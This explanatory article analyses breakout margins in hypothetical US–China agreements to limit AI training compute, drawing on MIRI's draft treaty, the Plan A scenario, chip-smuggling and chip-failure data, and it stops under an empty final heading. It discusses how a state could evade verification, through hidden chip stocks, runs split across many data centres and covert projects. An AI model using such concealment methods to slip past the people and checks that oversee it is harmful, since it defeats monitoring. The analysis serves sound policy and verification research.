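# Shifting AI breakout margins and the commitment problem in AI agreements

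## Breakout time, detection time and the margin between them

In an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), states promise not to build systems above a certain size or capability. A state could secretly break that promise, so the others need to know how long it would take to build a forbidden system and whether anyone could detect the work and respond before it was finished. The breakout margin is how much time, if any, would remain after that response before the system was complete. Arms controllers developed the idea for nuclear weapons, but it is harder to apply to AI because the quantities that determine the margin keep changing. States build chip factories, block each other's purchases, wear out old hardware and improve their software, and these changes affect states unequally. No international agreement limiting AI development appears to have been in force in early December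 2026, so most evidence about these margins comes from draft treaties, models, chip data and earlier arms agreements.

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to add no AI chips to their data centres and to train no AI system above a fixed size. When they sign, either would need about 18 months of cheating to build a forbidden system. Either would detect the other's cheating after about six months and need six more to respond effectively, which leaves each a margin of about six months. Over the next two years, B opens new chip plants, which the agreement permits because it counts only chips already in data centres, and B's engineers find ways to train the same system with less computation. B could now build the forbidden system in nine months, but A still needs 12 months to detect the cheating and respond, so B would finish three months before A could stop it. If A cheated, B would still have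 its six-month margin. Neither state has violated the agreement, but it now protects only B.

### The four quantities

Breakout time is how long a party needs, once it starts violating an agreement, to build the AI system the agreement forbids. Detection time is how long it takes another party to learn of the violation after it starts. Response time is how long that party then needs to remove the violator's gain. The breakout margin is breakout time minus both detection time and response time. If the margin is negative, cheating can succeed before the other party can respond. In the example, A's margin fell from 18 − 6 − 6 = 6 months to 9 − 6 − 6 = −3 months, while B's stayed at 6 months.

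A party's margin therefore depends on the other side's breakout time and on its own detection and response times, so two signatories of the same treaty can have quite different margins. A state with good satellites and spies but a slow, divided government may be worse off than a state that detects a breakout later but responds quickly.

Response time is easy to underestimate. It includes the weeks officials spend arguing over whether the evidence is good enough, and it ends only when the injured party has stopped the project, restored the balance by restarting its own, or undone the gain, for instance by disabling the violator's chips. Diplomatic protests don't count as a response, and neither do sanctions that hurt the violator's economy without stopping its project. If no available action would remove the gain, the margin is negative however early the warning comes.

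Governments can only estimate most of these quantities. A has to infer B's breakout time from B's chip purchases and published research and from A's own intelligence, and B has good reason to hide its best results. A cautious government will plan around the shortest breakout time it finds plausible, so it may act as if the margin is negative when it is still positive.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, built its work around the same comparison in the 1970s. Its standard agreement with member states calls for the timely detection of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, so the agency had to quantify both "timely" and "significant". A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.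 "Timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency estimates days for plutonium metal, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore aim to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month and of low-enriched uranium within about a year. The word "breakout" became familiar through Iran, where it meant the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted that time to be at least a year.

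### What an AI agreement would count

Computing capacity, or compute, is the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium. A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, sometimes trillions. In a training run, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust those numbers to improve its output. They measure the size of a run by the number of additions and multiplications it takes, usually written as FLOP, for floating-point operations. The totals are so large that they are given as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP means a one followed by 24 zeros. Running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference.

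All these operations run on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and it has become the usual standard for comparison. H100-equivalents measure other chips by their performance relative to one H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half. This simplifies a good deal, because chips of equal raw speed differ in memory and in how quickly they pass data to one another, which matters when thousands of them work on a single model.

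At full nominal speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a run of 10^24 operations, while 10,000 would need a little over a day. Real runs reach only part of the nominal speed, so both would take longer, but the difference would still be very large.

People who draft AI agreements start with chips mainly because chips are easier to track than algorithms or data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that states can verify limits on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and because a developer needs thousands of them to work at the frontier. Few companies make these chips, so inspectors can start counting with the manufacturers. Algorithms and data affect a model's capabilities as much as chips do, but they are information, and a researcher can carry an algorithm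 across a border in their head.

Compute is much harder to inspect than uranium. Inspectors can wipe up particles left by enrichment and check that the year's quantities of uranium add up, but computation leaves very little behind. A large data centre is easy to find by its size and electricity use, yet from the outside a hall of chips serving ordinary customers looks much like one training a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues start their monitoring by distinguishing inference from training, and they think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to do it. A violator's gain is also harder to take back. Inspectors can weigh and remove a stock of uranium, but the owner of a trained model can copy the file before they arrive.

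Uneven progress is the other difficulty. An AI agreement has no settled equivalent of the 25 kilograms because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. Whatever that scale is, it shrinks as better algorithms and data rapidly increase the capability that a fixed number of operations produces, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not halve because of a new idea. The dangerous scale also shrinks at different speeds in different places. If one laboratory finds a better training method and keeps it to itself, every other party's margin falls even though no chips have moved.

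### Two proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the fullest draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, open to all states, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely, potentially for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, which would need its approval. Smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about half a million dollars' worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence services and police would find existing chips through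 sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Because better algorithms could raise capability without larger runs, the coalition would also restrict research that advances frontier AI or weakens verification. Members would enforce the rules with sanctions and, as a last resort, by disrupting a violator's project.

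These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that two models already in public use, DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, several times the proposed ceiling. They chose a cautious figure because they do not know where the danger begins. The low ceiling also widens the margin, since a cheat who starts far below the dangerous level needs longer to reach it. The cluster rule helps too. By the arithmetic above, 16 hidden H100s would pass 10^22 operations in about a week but would take years to reach 10^24, so a serious violator would have to gather or link many such clusters, which the other parties could notice. The draft allows the thresholds to change once the agreement is in effect. Scher and colleagues think their scheme would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but they also say that advances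 in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it does not exist.

Plan A, released in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes only good decisions and its rivals behave as they naturally would. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor who is not a listed co-author, the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may enter. The group estimates that 98.5% of existing chips are traceable. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. From the early 2030s both countries raise a common ceiling on AI capability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s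 they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and put those systems to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people intend. Around 2040, if the solution holds up, they hand some powers of government to the AIs, including control over nuclear weapons.

Plan A assumes that a hostile government has hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips and is training the most dangerous system it can. Inspectors may never find these chips, so the plan cannot count on inspections for a positive margin and relies on a long breakout time instead. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's own calculation that gaining a decisive advantage with the hidden chips would take more than a decade, by which time the two countries should have what they want from the deal. That estimate depends heavily on the 98.5% figure, and breakout time would be considerably shorter if a state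 managed to hide 5% of its chips. Astral Codex Ten also concedes that improving chips and algorithms will eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on hardware that a university could own. From then on, breakout time gets shorter while detection time gets longer, and an agreement of this type stops working.

In both schemes the United States gives up a lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks. The AI Futures Project expects China to accept partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, which seems a sensible guess. Plan A stipulates American consent as part of its premise that the United States chooses wisely, so it does not explain why a state that is ahead would sign.

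### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. Their officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, they held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was not clear which incidents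 would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Such a channel could shorten response time after an accident, when both sides want the facts quickly. It would help much less with deliberate cheating, because the side that knows about it has a reason to stay silent. Neither government has publicly accepted a cap on chips or training runs, so there is not yet an agreed limit to break out of.

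Language on AI cooperation became warmer in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting on 19 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone for a president who had resisted regulation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes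 that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from 聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group, gave 27 November as the confirmed date for the next session of the dialogue. Three days before that, the caption to an opinion article on the Chinese business site Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round only as due in November. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December, and it remains unclear whether the two teams met on that day or what they agreed.

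## How breakout time is calculated and what shifts it

A planner can estimate an AI breakout time with the sum an engineer would use to schedule a training run, plus an allowance for preparation:

breakout time = set-up time + operations needed ÷ (chips diverted × speed per chip × utilisation)

Multiplying the quantities in brackets gives the number of operations the cheat's chips complete each second. Utilisation is the fraction of their nominal speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below one because processors in a large cluster spend much of a run waiting for data or for one another. Failed runs and other mistakes would lengthen a real project, but the formula leaves them out, as would a rival planning for the worst.

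### What observers can see

Speed per chip is the easiest term to estimate because manufacturers publish it. Counting chips in H100-equivalents already accounts for speed, since each H100-equivalent represents about 10^15 operations per second.

Governments know much less about how many chips a rival could divert. They can add up factory output and sales, but a cheat would use chips missing from those records. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests how large the error could be. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. Much smuggling goes unnoticed, so it put the true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing capacity. A training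 run that would take 100 days on 290,000 H100-equivalents would take about 18 days on 1.6 million.

Only the cheat can measure its chips' utilisation. A planner's assumptions about utilisation, and about the number format the chips work in, change the estimated breakout time a good deal. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. That is roughly 1.3 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, a rate an H100 can exceed only in a lower-precision format. A planner who assumed 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation would expect less than a third as many operations from the same chips.

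A cheating party can also spread the work over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and roughly 500 data centres around the world already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They doubt that anyone could reliably identify such sites by their power use. Splitting the run might cost 30% more, which a government set on cheating would readily accept. The extra work lengthens breakout time a little, but the concealment could lengthen detection time by much more.

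The number of operations needed is harder to estimate than any of this, because nobody has built the forbidden system. Planners have to extrapolate from existing models and guess how good the cheat's unpublished methods are. They also have to base the estimate on the system that the agreement exists to prevent, which may be much larger than the smallest system it bans. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about seven hours, but a model of that size would give the cheat very little advantage. If a dangerous model already exists and the cheat obtains a copy, the cheat needs only some further training, or none.

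Set-up time covers moving the chips, connecting them, supplying power, gathering data and testing the software. Satellites may detect new buildings and power lines, but not work inside an existing building. A state can also do most of this work before it breaks any rule, so set-up time is the easiest part of breakout time to shorten.

### A worked example

Suppose state A can divert 100,000 H100-equivalents and run them at 40% utilisation. They complete 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The forbidden system needs 10^27 operations, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or 289 days. With 30 days of set-up, A's breakout time is 319 days. Its rival, state B, needs 90 days to detect the violation and respond, which leaves B a margin of 229 days.

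If better algorithms cut the operations needed by two-thirds every year, then a year after signing the run takes A 96 days and B's margin is 36 days. After two years the run takes 32 days, and A finishes 28 days before B can stop it. B's margin runs out after about 17 months, even though A has added no chips and B's inspectors work just as quickly.

B could try to recover the lost time by detecting and responding faster, but it can't get back to its original margin of 229 days. After one year, A's whole breakout time is only 126 days, so even instant detection and response would leave B 103 days short.

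Suppose also that B can divert half as many chips as A, and that A, like B, needs 90 days to detect a violation and respond.

| | At signing | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's training run | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| B's training run | 579 days | 193 days | 64 days |
| Difference between the runs | 290 days | 97 days | 32 days |
| B's margin if A cheats | 229 days | 36 days | −28 days |
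| A's margin if B cheats | 519 days | 133 days | 4 days |

B's run always takes twice as long as A's, because both states use the same algorithms and the ratio depends only on their chips. As both runs get shorter, so does the gap between them. If the agreement collapsed on the day of signing and both states raced, A would finish more than nine months ahead. If it collapsed two years later, A's lead would be about a month, which a delayed shipment or a failed run could use up. A state that relies on its larger chip stock for protection if the deal fails therefore loses most of that protection, even if its share of the chips stays the same.

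The agreement also stops protecting B first, because its rival has more chips. After two years, A still has a margin of four days, but no government would rely on a margin that short.

Changes in chip stocks can also shift the balance. If B doubles its stock during the first year and A's stays the same, both need 96 days for the run and A loses its lead. A's margin against B falls to 36 days, compared with 133 if only algorithms had improved. New chip factories could shift a real balance in this way, and chip failures in an ageing stock would lengthen its owner's breakout time.

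### How fast algorithms improve

Scher and Thiergart take the threefold rate in the example from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared language models released over about a decade and measured how many operations each needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That interval corresponds to an improvement of between 1.8-fold and more than fivefold a year. In the worked example, B's margin after one year would be 100 days at the slow end and minus five at the fast end, so the agreement could either work or fail. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year, which would leave B 12 days. Even a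 perfect measurement of past models would leave the future rate uncertain, because the compute needed for a system nobody has built could fall faster or slower than the compute needed for familiar ones.

Scher and Thiergart report that better hardware lets a dollar buy about 1.3 times as much computation each year. This helps a state only if it is still allowed to buy chips. Computation per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year, so a hidden site needs less power and is harder to find. After three years at that rate, new chips matching 5,000 H100s would draw about 1.5 megawatts instead of 6.

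Scher and Thiergart infer from these trends that a monitoring regime must either cover more and more compute over time or cover a great deal from the start. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a rule's compute limit must fall threefold each year to keep catching every cluster able to train a given model within a given time. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years, at which point inspectors would be looking for single machines. Scher and Thiergart also worry that a violator might one day pool gaming chips for training, though they expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice any large attempt.

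How much this matters depends on why the parties signed. Scher and Thiergart point out that whoever has the most chips can usually use a better algorithm to train a more capable model than others can. If the parties mainly fear that a rival will overtake them, they can concentrate on the owners of very large chip stocks, who benefit from the same improvements as everyone else. If they fear a system that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, a lead doesn't protect them, and every improvement reduces the number of chips needed to build that system.

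An agreement might slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test ideas. But the agreement would last for years, and AI systems may do more and more of the research during that time. Scher and Thiergart think this automation could make progress faster than it is now.

Breakout time can also fall suddenly. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and a joint body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that a defector could adopt all the banned techniques almost instantly. If three years of banned methods together offered a 27-fold saving, A's run in the worked example would shrink from 289 days to 11. Planners would have to assume the shorter time from the day the methods became public, even if no one had used them.

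### The hidden project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project explores this problem in a branch of Plan A in which China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and around half of them are used for AI research and development. The world total fits the group's earlier projections. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has the world's stock growing 2.25 times a year to 100 million in December 2027, and another year at that pace would bring it to 225 million. Because both numbers come from the same group, their agreement is more a consistency check than independent support.

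The hidden stock is therefore 0.25% of the total. The supplement on covert projects, which a reader quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China runs an equally competent diversion programme from a year before the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the Plan A team, gives a median of about 0.5%. Out of 200 million chips, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million and the median is one million, so the project in the story is about half the size of the median estimate. The 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten described as untraceable is just above the top of the range.

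Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was already above 500,000, when the world had far fewer chips. But Epoch AI counted chips that got past American export enforcement, many of which Chinese companies may use openly, while Plan A's hidden chips must also escape a joint search with access to factory and customer records. Many of the chips smuggled before 2026 will also be old or broken by 2029. Even so, with 660,000 chips smuggled, a figure near the bottom of the group's range seems optimistic.

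At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents complete 2 × 10^20 operations a second, so they would finish the 10^27-operation run from the worked example in 58 days. A run of 10^28 would take them 19 months, and one of 10^29 nearly 16 years. The group's estimate that a hidden project needs more than a decade is therefore plausible only if training the dangerous system takes a very large amount of compute and continues to do so.

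A comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a review of the scenario and its critics, puts the compute needed for Agent-5 at 4 × 10^28 operations and assumes that chips run at 30% utilisation. Agent-5 is the superintelligent system in the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027. At that rate, 500,000 chips would need about eight and a half years. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the project could use every improvement, it would finish sooner by waiting. After two years, the run would need a ninth of the operations and take about 11 months, for a total of under three years.

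Plan A tries to prevent this by restricting algorithmic progress and letting legal AI improve mainly through more chips, because inspectors can guard chips but ideas leak to covert projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much would leak under three levels of secrecy, assuming that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. If companies publish nearly all their code and algorithms, covert projects could use about 38% of total progress. The share falls to 24% if selected auditors work in isolation and pass on approved findings, and to 7% if almost nothing gets out. But secrecy would also keep the public and outside researchers from seeing most of the evidence on whether the systems are safe. The group prefers openness, even though it shortens breakout time.

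Some readers doubted that a covert project would need more than ten years, since the pause in Plan A begins only about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence. The group answered that compute drives most of the progress and the project would have very little of it. According to a comment from the Plan A side under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, it would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. If progress were proportional to compute, one year's work would take 30 years. Leaks would shorten that, and a decade or so is a reasonable estimate, but it rests on a model of AI research that nobody can test at this scale.

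The group puts the chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the broader risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20%. The group gives a much higher chance, 50%, that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. It says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain, so its percentages are best read as informed guesses.

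The sharpest disagreement is over whether there is a kind of AI that needs far less compute. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* noted that 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which the commenter took as the median size of a secret project, could perform at least 1.5 million times the 10^15 operations a second that a human brain may need. A project that learned to build brain-like AI could run more than a million minds on its hidden chips. The Plan A side replied that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that sudden leaps on small amounts of compute have been rare. This is fair evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about the ten years or so that the deal in Plan A would have to last, especially if AI systems are doing much of the research.

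In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full scenario that contains Plan A, one commenter proposed keeping such a method secret by placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know the method, and each could run it on chips the other had not found. The deal would survive only if both were so afraid of losing control of the AI that neither would use the method, even in secret.

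## How a frozen stock of AI chips loses value

If an agreement stops its parties from adding chips, their existing chips will slowly break, which over enough years should lengthen every party's breakout time. It is hard to tell from published figures how fast this would happen, partly because the industry uses "depreciation" to mean three different things: physical failure, obsolescence as newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity, and the accounting practice of spreading a chip's cost over a fixed number of years chosen in advance.

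Of these, only physical failure reduces the capacity of a state that wants to cheat. An H100 bought in 2023 still runs at its original speed no matter how good newer chips are, and a government racing to build a forbidden system won't worry much about its electricity bill.

### How often chips fail

The most widely used failure figure comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s and published a list of the failures. Over 54 days, faulty processors interrupted the run 148 times and faults in the chips' memory 72 times, according to Lockwood's notes on the reliability of large clusters. If Meta had lost a chip in each of these interruptions, it would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported this estimate along with a simple projection of 27% over three years. Epoch AI counts 268 chip-related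 failures in the same run, which gives about 11% a year.

Both rates probably overstate permanent losses, since many chips work again after a restart. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,056 Nvidia chips in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. When part of a chip's memory fails, the chip can often switch to a spare row. The older A100s did this after all 34 of their uncorrectable memory errors, and the H100s did so after 16 of 24. Delta's machines were available more than 99% of the time. However, the H100 records cover only 146 days, and those chips were busy 41% of the time on average, so the records are weak evidence of how chips hold up after years of heavy use.

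Other operators have had higher failure rates. The 18,688 Nvidia chips in Titan, an older American supercomputer, each failed once every 2.9 years on average. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running when hardware breaks, cites IBM's report that 2–5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month. If none of that equipment had returned to service, IBM would have lost between 22% and 46% of it in a year. Much of it did need repair by the manufacturer, which a state under export controls might not be able to get.

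How fast a stock of chips shrinks depends on when the chips fail as well as on the average failure rate. If 9% of the remaining chips fail each year, the stock shrinks by 17% in two years and 38% in five. Epoch AI instead assumes that chips wear out with age, with an average life of five years and a standard deviation of 18 months. A stock of new chips would then lose under 1% in its first year, 2% by the end of the second, 25% by the end of the fourth and half by the end of the fifth. The five-year average is only a midpoint between estimates that range from three years to more than nine.

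Nobody has had much reason to settle how long AI chips last, because the world's stock is growing so fast that old chips hardly affect the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database doesn't subtract retired chips. When Epoch AI varied the average life from three years to nine, its estimate of growth in the world's Nvidia capacity stayed at 2.3 times a year. In a frozen stock, half the chips would have failed after three years if the average life were three years, but almost none if it were nine.

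### Three years or six

Obsolescence is much better measured. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), faster than the 30% a year that Scher and Thiergart used in 2024. Computation per watt improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, so Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much work per watt as the A100 did four years earlier. Epoch AI also measured how long developers keep using a chip to train the largest models. For five designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last such model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5.

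Companies generally assume longer lives in their accounts. Cloud companies had assumed about six years, which analysts in AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) called too optimistic. A $30,000 chip reduces reported profit by $5,000 a year if its cost is spread over six years, and by $10,000 a year if spread over three. From January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, partly because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Some newer cloud firms that specialise in AI assume four to five years, according to SiliconANGLE.

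Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called the longer depreciation schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, replied that software updates and demand for inference keep old chips useful.

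*Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that AI chips have short lives because heat and electrical stress wear them out sooner than the accounts assume, and because newer chips make the survivors uneconomic. Its example is Nvidia's GB200, which runs trained models four to five times as fast as an H100. The center's follow-up, *AI Chip Lifespans*, argues that an H100 is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than its work can earn, and that rental prices don't suggest strong demand for old chips.

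Nvidia disagrees. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reported that its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2025 that chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but Microsoft's retirement schedule gives her some support. *On GPU Depreciation*, a post by ornncompute, notes that Microsoft's Azure retired its services on three older Nvidia chips seven to nine years after the chips' launch, and planned to retire the V100 after about seven and a half. These periods run from the launch of each design, so many individual chips will have served for less time. Azure may also have replaced broken ones.

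Much of the disagreement over whether chips last three years or six is about money. A chip can work for six years but be profitable for only three, so both camps can be right. For a frozen stock, the evidence on hardware is more useful. Companies retire working chips mainly because they can buy better ones. If an agreement forbids that, they have good reason to keep the old ones running, so frozen chips would probably stay in service longer than chips do in today's market.

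### What ageing does to the margin

In the worked example, state A needs 289 days for the forbidden run at signing. Suppose that 9% of its 100,000 H100-equivalents fail each year and that algorithmic efficiency still triples each year. After one year A has 91,000 working chips, and the run takes 106 days instead of the 96 it would take with no failures. After two years it takes 39 days instead of 32. B's margin runs out after about 19 months, less than two months later than it would if no chips failed.

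If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, a share 1 − 1/g of the chips would have to fail each year to keep A's breakout time steady. For a threefold gain that is two-thirds of the chips, far more than would fail if chips lasted three years on average. For a 1.8-fold gain, the slow end of the range that Ho and colleagues estimated, it is 44%, which is still close to the worst reading of IBM's figures with no repairs.

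Failures also slow a training run. Meta's Llama run suffered 419 unplanned interruptions, about one every three hours, and its chips achieved around 38% of their nominal speed, close to the 40% in the worked example. A survey cited in *ReviveMoE* reports that an earlier Meta project, OPT-175B, spent 56% of its training time dealing with failures. If an ageing cluster forced A's utilisation down from 40% to 30%, the 106-day run would take 141 days. This delay is longer than the one caused by a year of chip losses, though a well-prepared cheat could avoid some of it with better software.

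### Three rules for replacing chips

An agreement has to specify what happens when a chip fails. It could forbid new chips, allow one new chip for each failed one, or allow replacements until the owner's total performance is back at a fixed level. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does none of these, because it lets production continue. The notes to the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, describe a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A ban would be simpler to police, but ordinary users would lose whatever the new chips could have done for them.

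Suppose that A can buy replacements 2.3 times as powerful as an H100, which is roughly how Google's TPUv7 compares, while B can only get chips equal to an H100. Both states start with H100s, B has half as many as A, and 9% of each state's chips fail every year. With a threefold yearly algorithmic gain, the position two years after signing would be:

| Rule | A's stock (H100-equivalents) | B's stock (H100-equivalents) | B's margin if A cheats | A's margin if B cheats |
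|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 82,800 | 41,400 | −21 days | 18 days |
| One-for-one replacement | 122,300 | 50,000 | −34 days | 4 days |
| Fixed total performance | 100,000 | 50,000 | −28 days | 4 days |

No rule preserves B's margin. The best and worst rules differ by 13 days, while the second year of algorithmic progress alone cut B's margin by 64 days when no chips failed.

A ban on new chips shrinks both parties' stocks, equally in the table, but one party's chips will usually be older. Suppose that A's chips are new, B's are already three years old, and both wear out as Epoch AI assumes. Two years later A has lost 2% of its chips and B has lost 45%. B would then need 117 days for the forbidden run, so A's margin is 57 days if B cheats, while B's margin is −27 days if A cheats. A government that expected to be in B's position would want a longer period of buying before the freeze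 or a different rule. The party with more spares has a similar advantage, because it can replace failed chips while the other's stock shrinks.

Replacing chips one for one keeps the count the same but lets the total performance of A's stock grow by about a fifth in two years. The size of this advantage depends on what each side can buy. According to Epoch AI's sales data, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 in 2025 bought about seven times as much performance as a dollar spent on the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia sold to China under American export rules. Chinese manufacturers could make up part of the difference, though probably with weaker chips than A's.

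The drafters also have to define failure carefully. If A could replace any chip it chose, then after two years it could upgrade all 100,000 and finish the forbidden run in 14 days. A treaty that used the six-year accounting life and let each party replace a sixth of its stock every year would have the same problem on a smaller scale. After one year A would have about 122,000 H100-equivalents, although only 9,000 of its chips had failed.

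A limit on total performance closes most of that gap. A could replace 9,000 failed H100s with only about 3,900 of the better chips, which would save electricity and floor space but not raise its total rated performance. B might still be unable to fill its quota, though. If it could get no replacements, its stock would fall to 41,400 while A's stayed at 100,000.

The figure on paper can also mislead, because H100-equivalents ignore differences in memory and in the links between chips. A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity by the usual measure grew 2.6-fold. A party could therefore replace failed chips with ones that have more memory and faster links, stay under its limit and run far more AI researchers than before. An agreement that measured both kinds of capacity would be fairer,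 but its parties would have to agree on a more complicated formula and revise it with each generation of chips.

### When production continues elsewhere

A frozen stock of chips also loses value relative to everyone else's chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 per year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

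Suppose that these two countries freeze their stocks with 82% of the world's compute between them, and that everyone else's stock grows 2.3 times a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for Nvidia chips worldwide. If no frozen chips fail, the two countries' share falls to 66% after one year and 46% after two. If 9% of their chips fail each year, it falls to 64% and 42%. Growth outside the agreement causes much more of this decline than chip failures do. The rest of the world could expand this fast only if manufacturers sent it a large part of their output, which the two governments would probably try to prevent.

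These sales don't change A's or B's breakout time, but they reduce the lead either state would have over outsiders if the agreement collapsed. They also shorten the time until a state that never signed can build the forbidden system itself.

### Whether ageing makes a freeze safer

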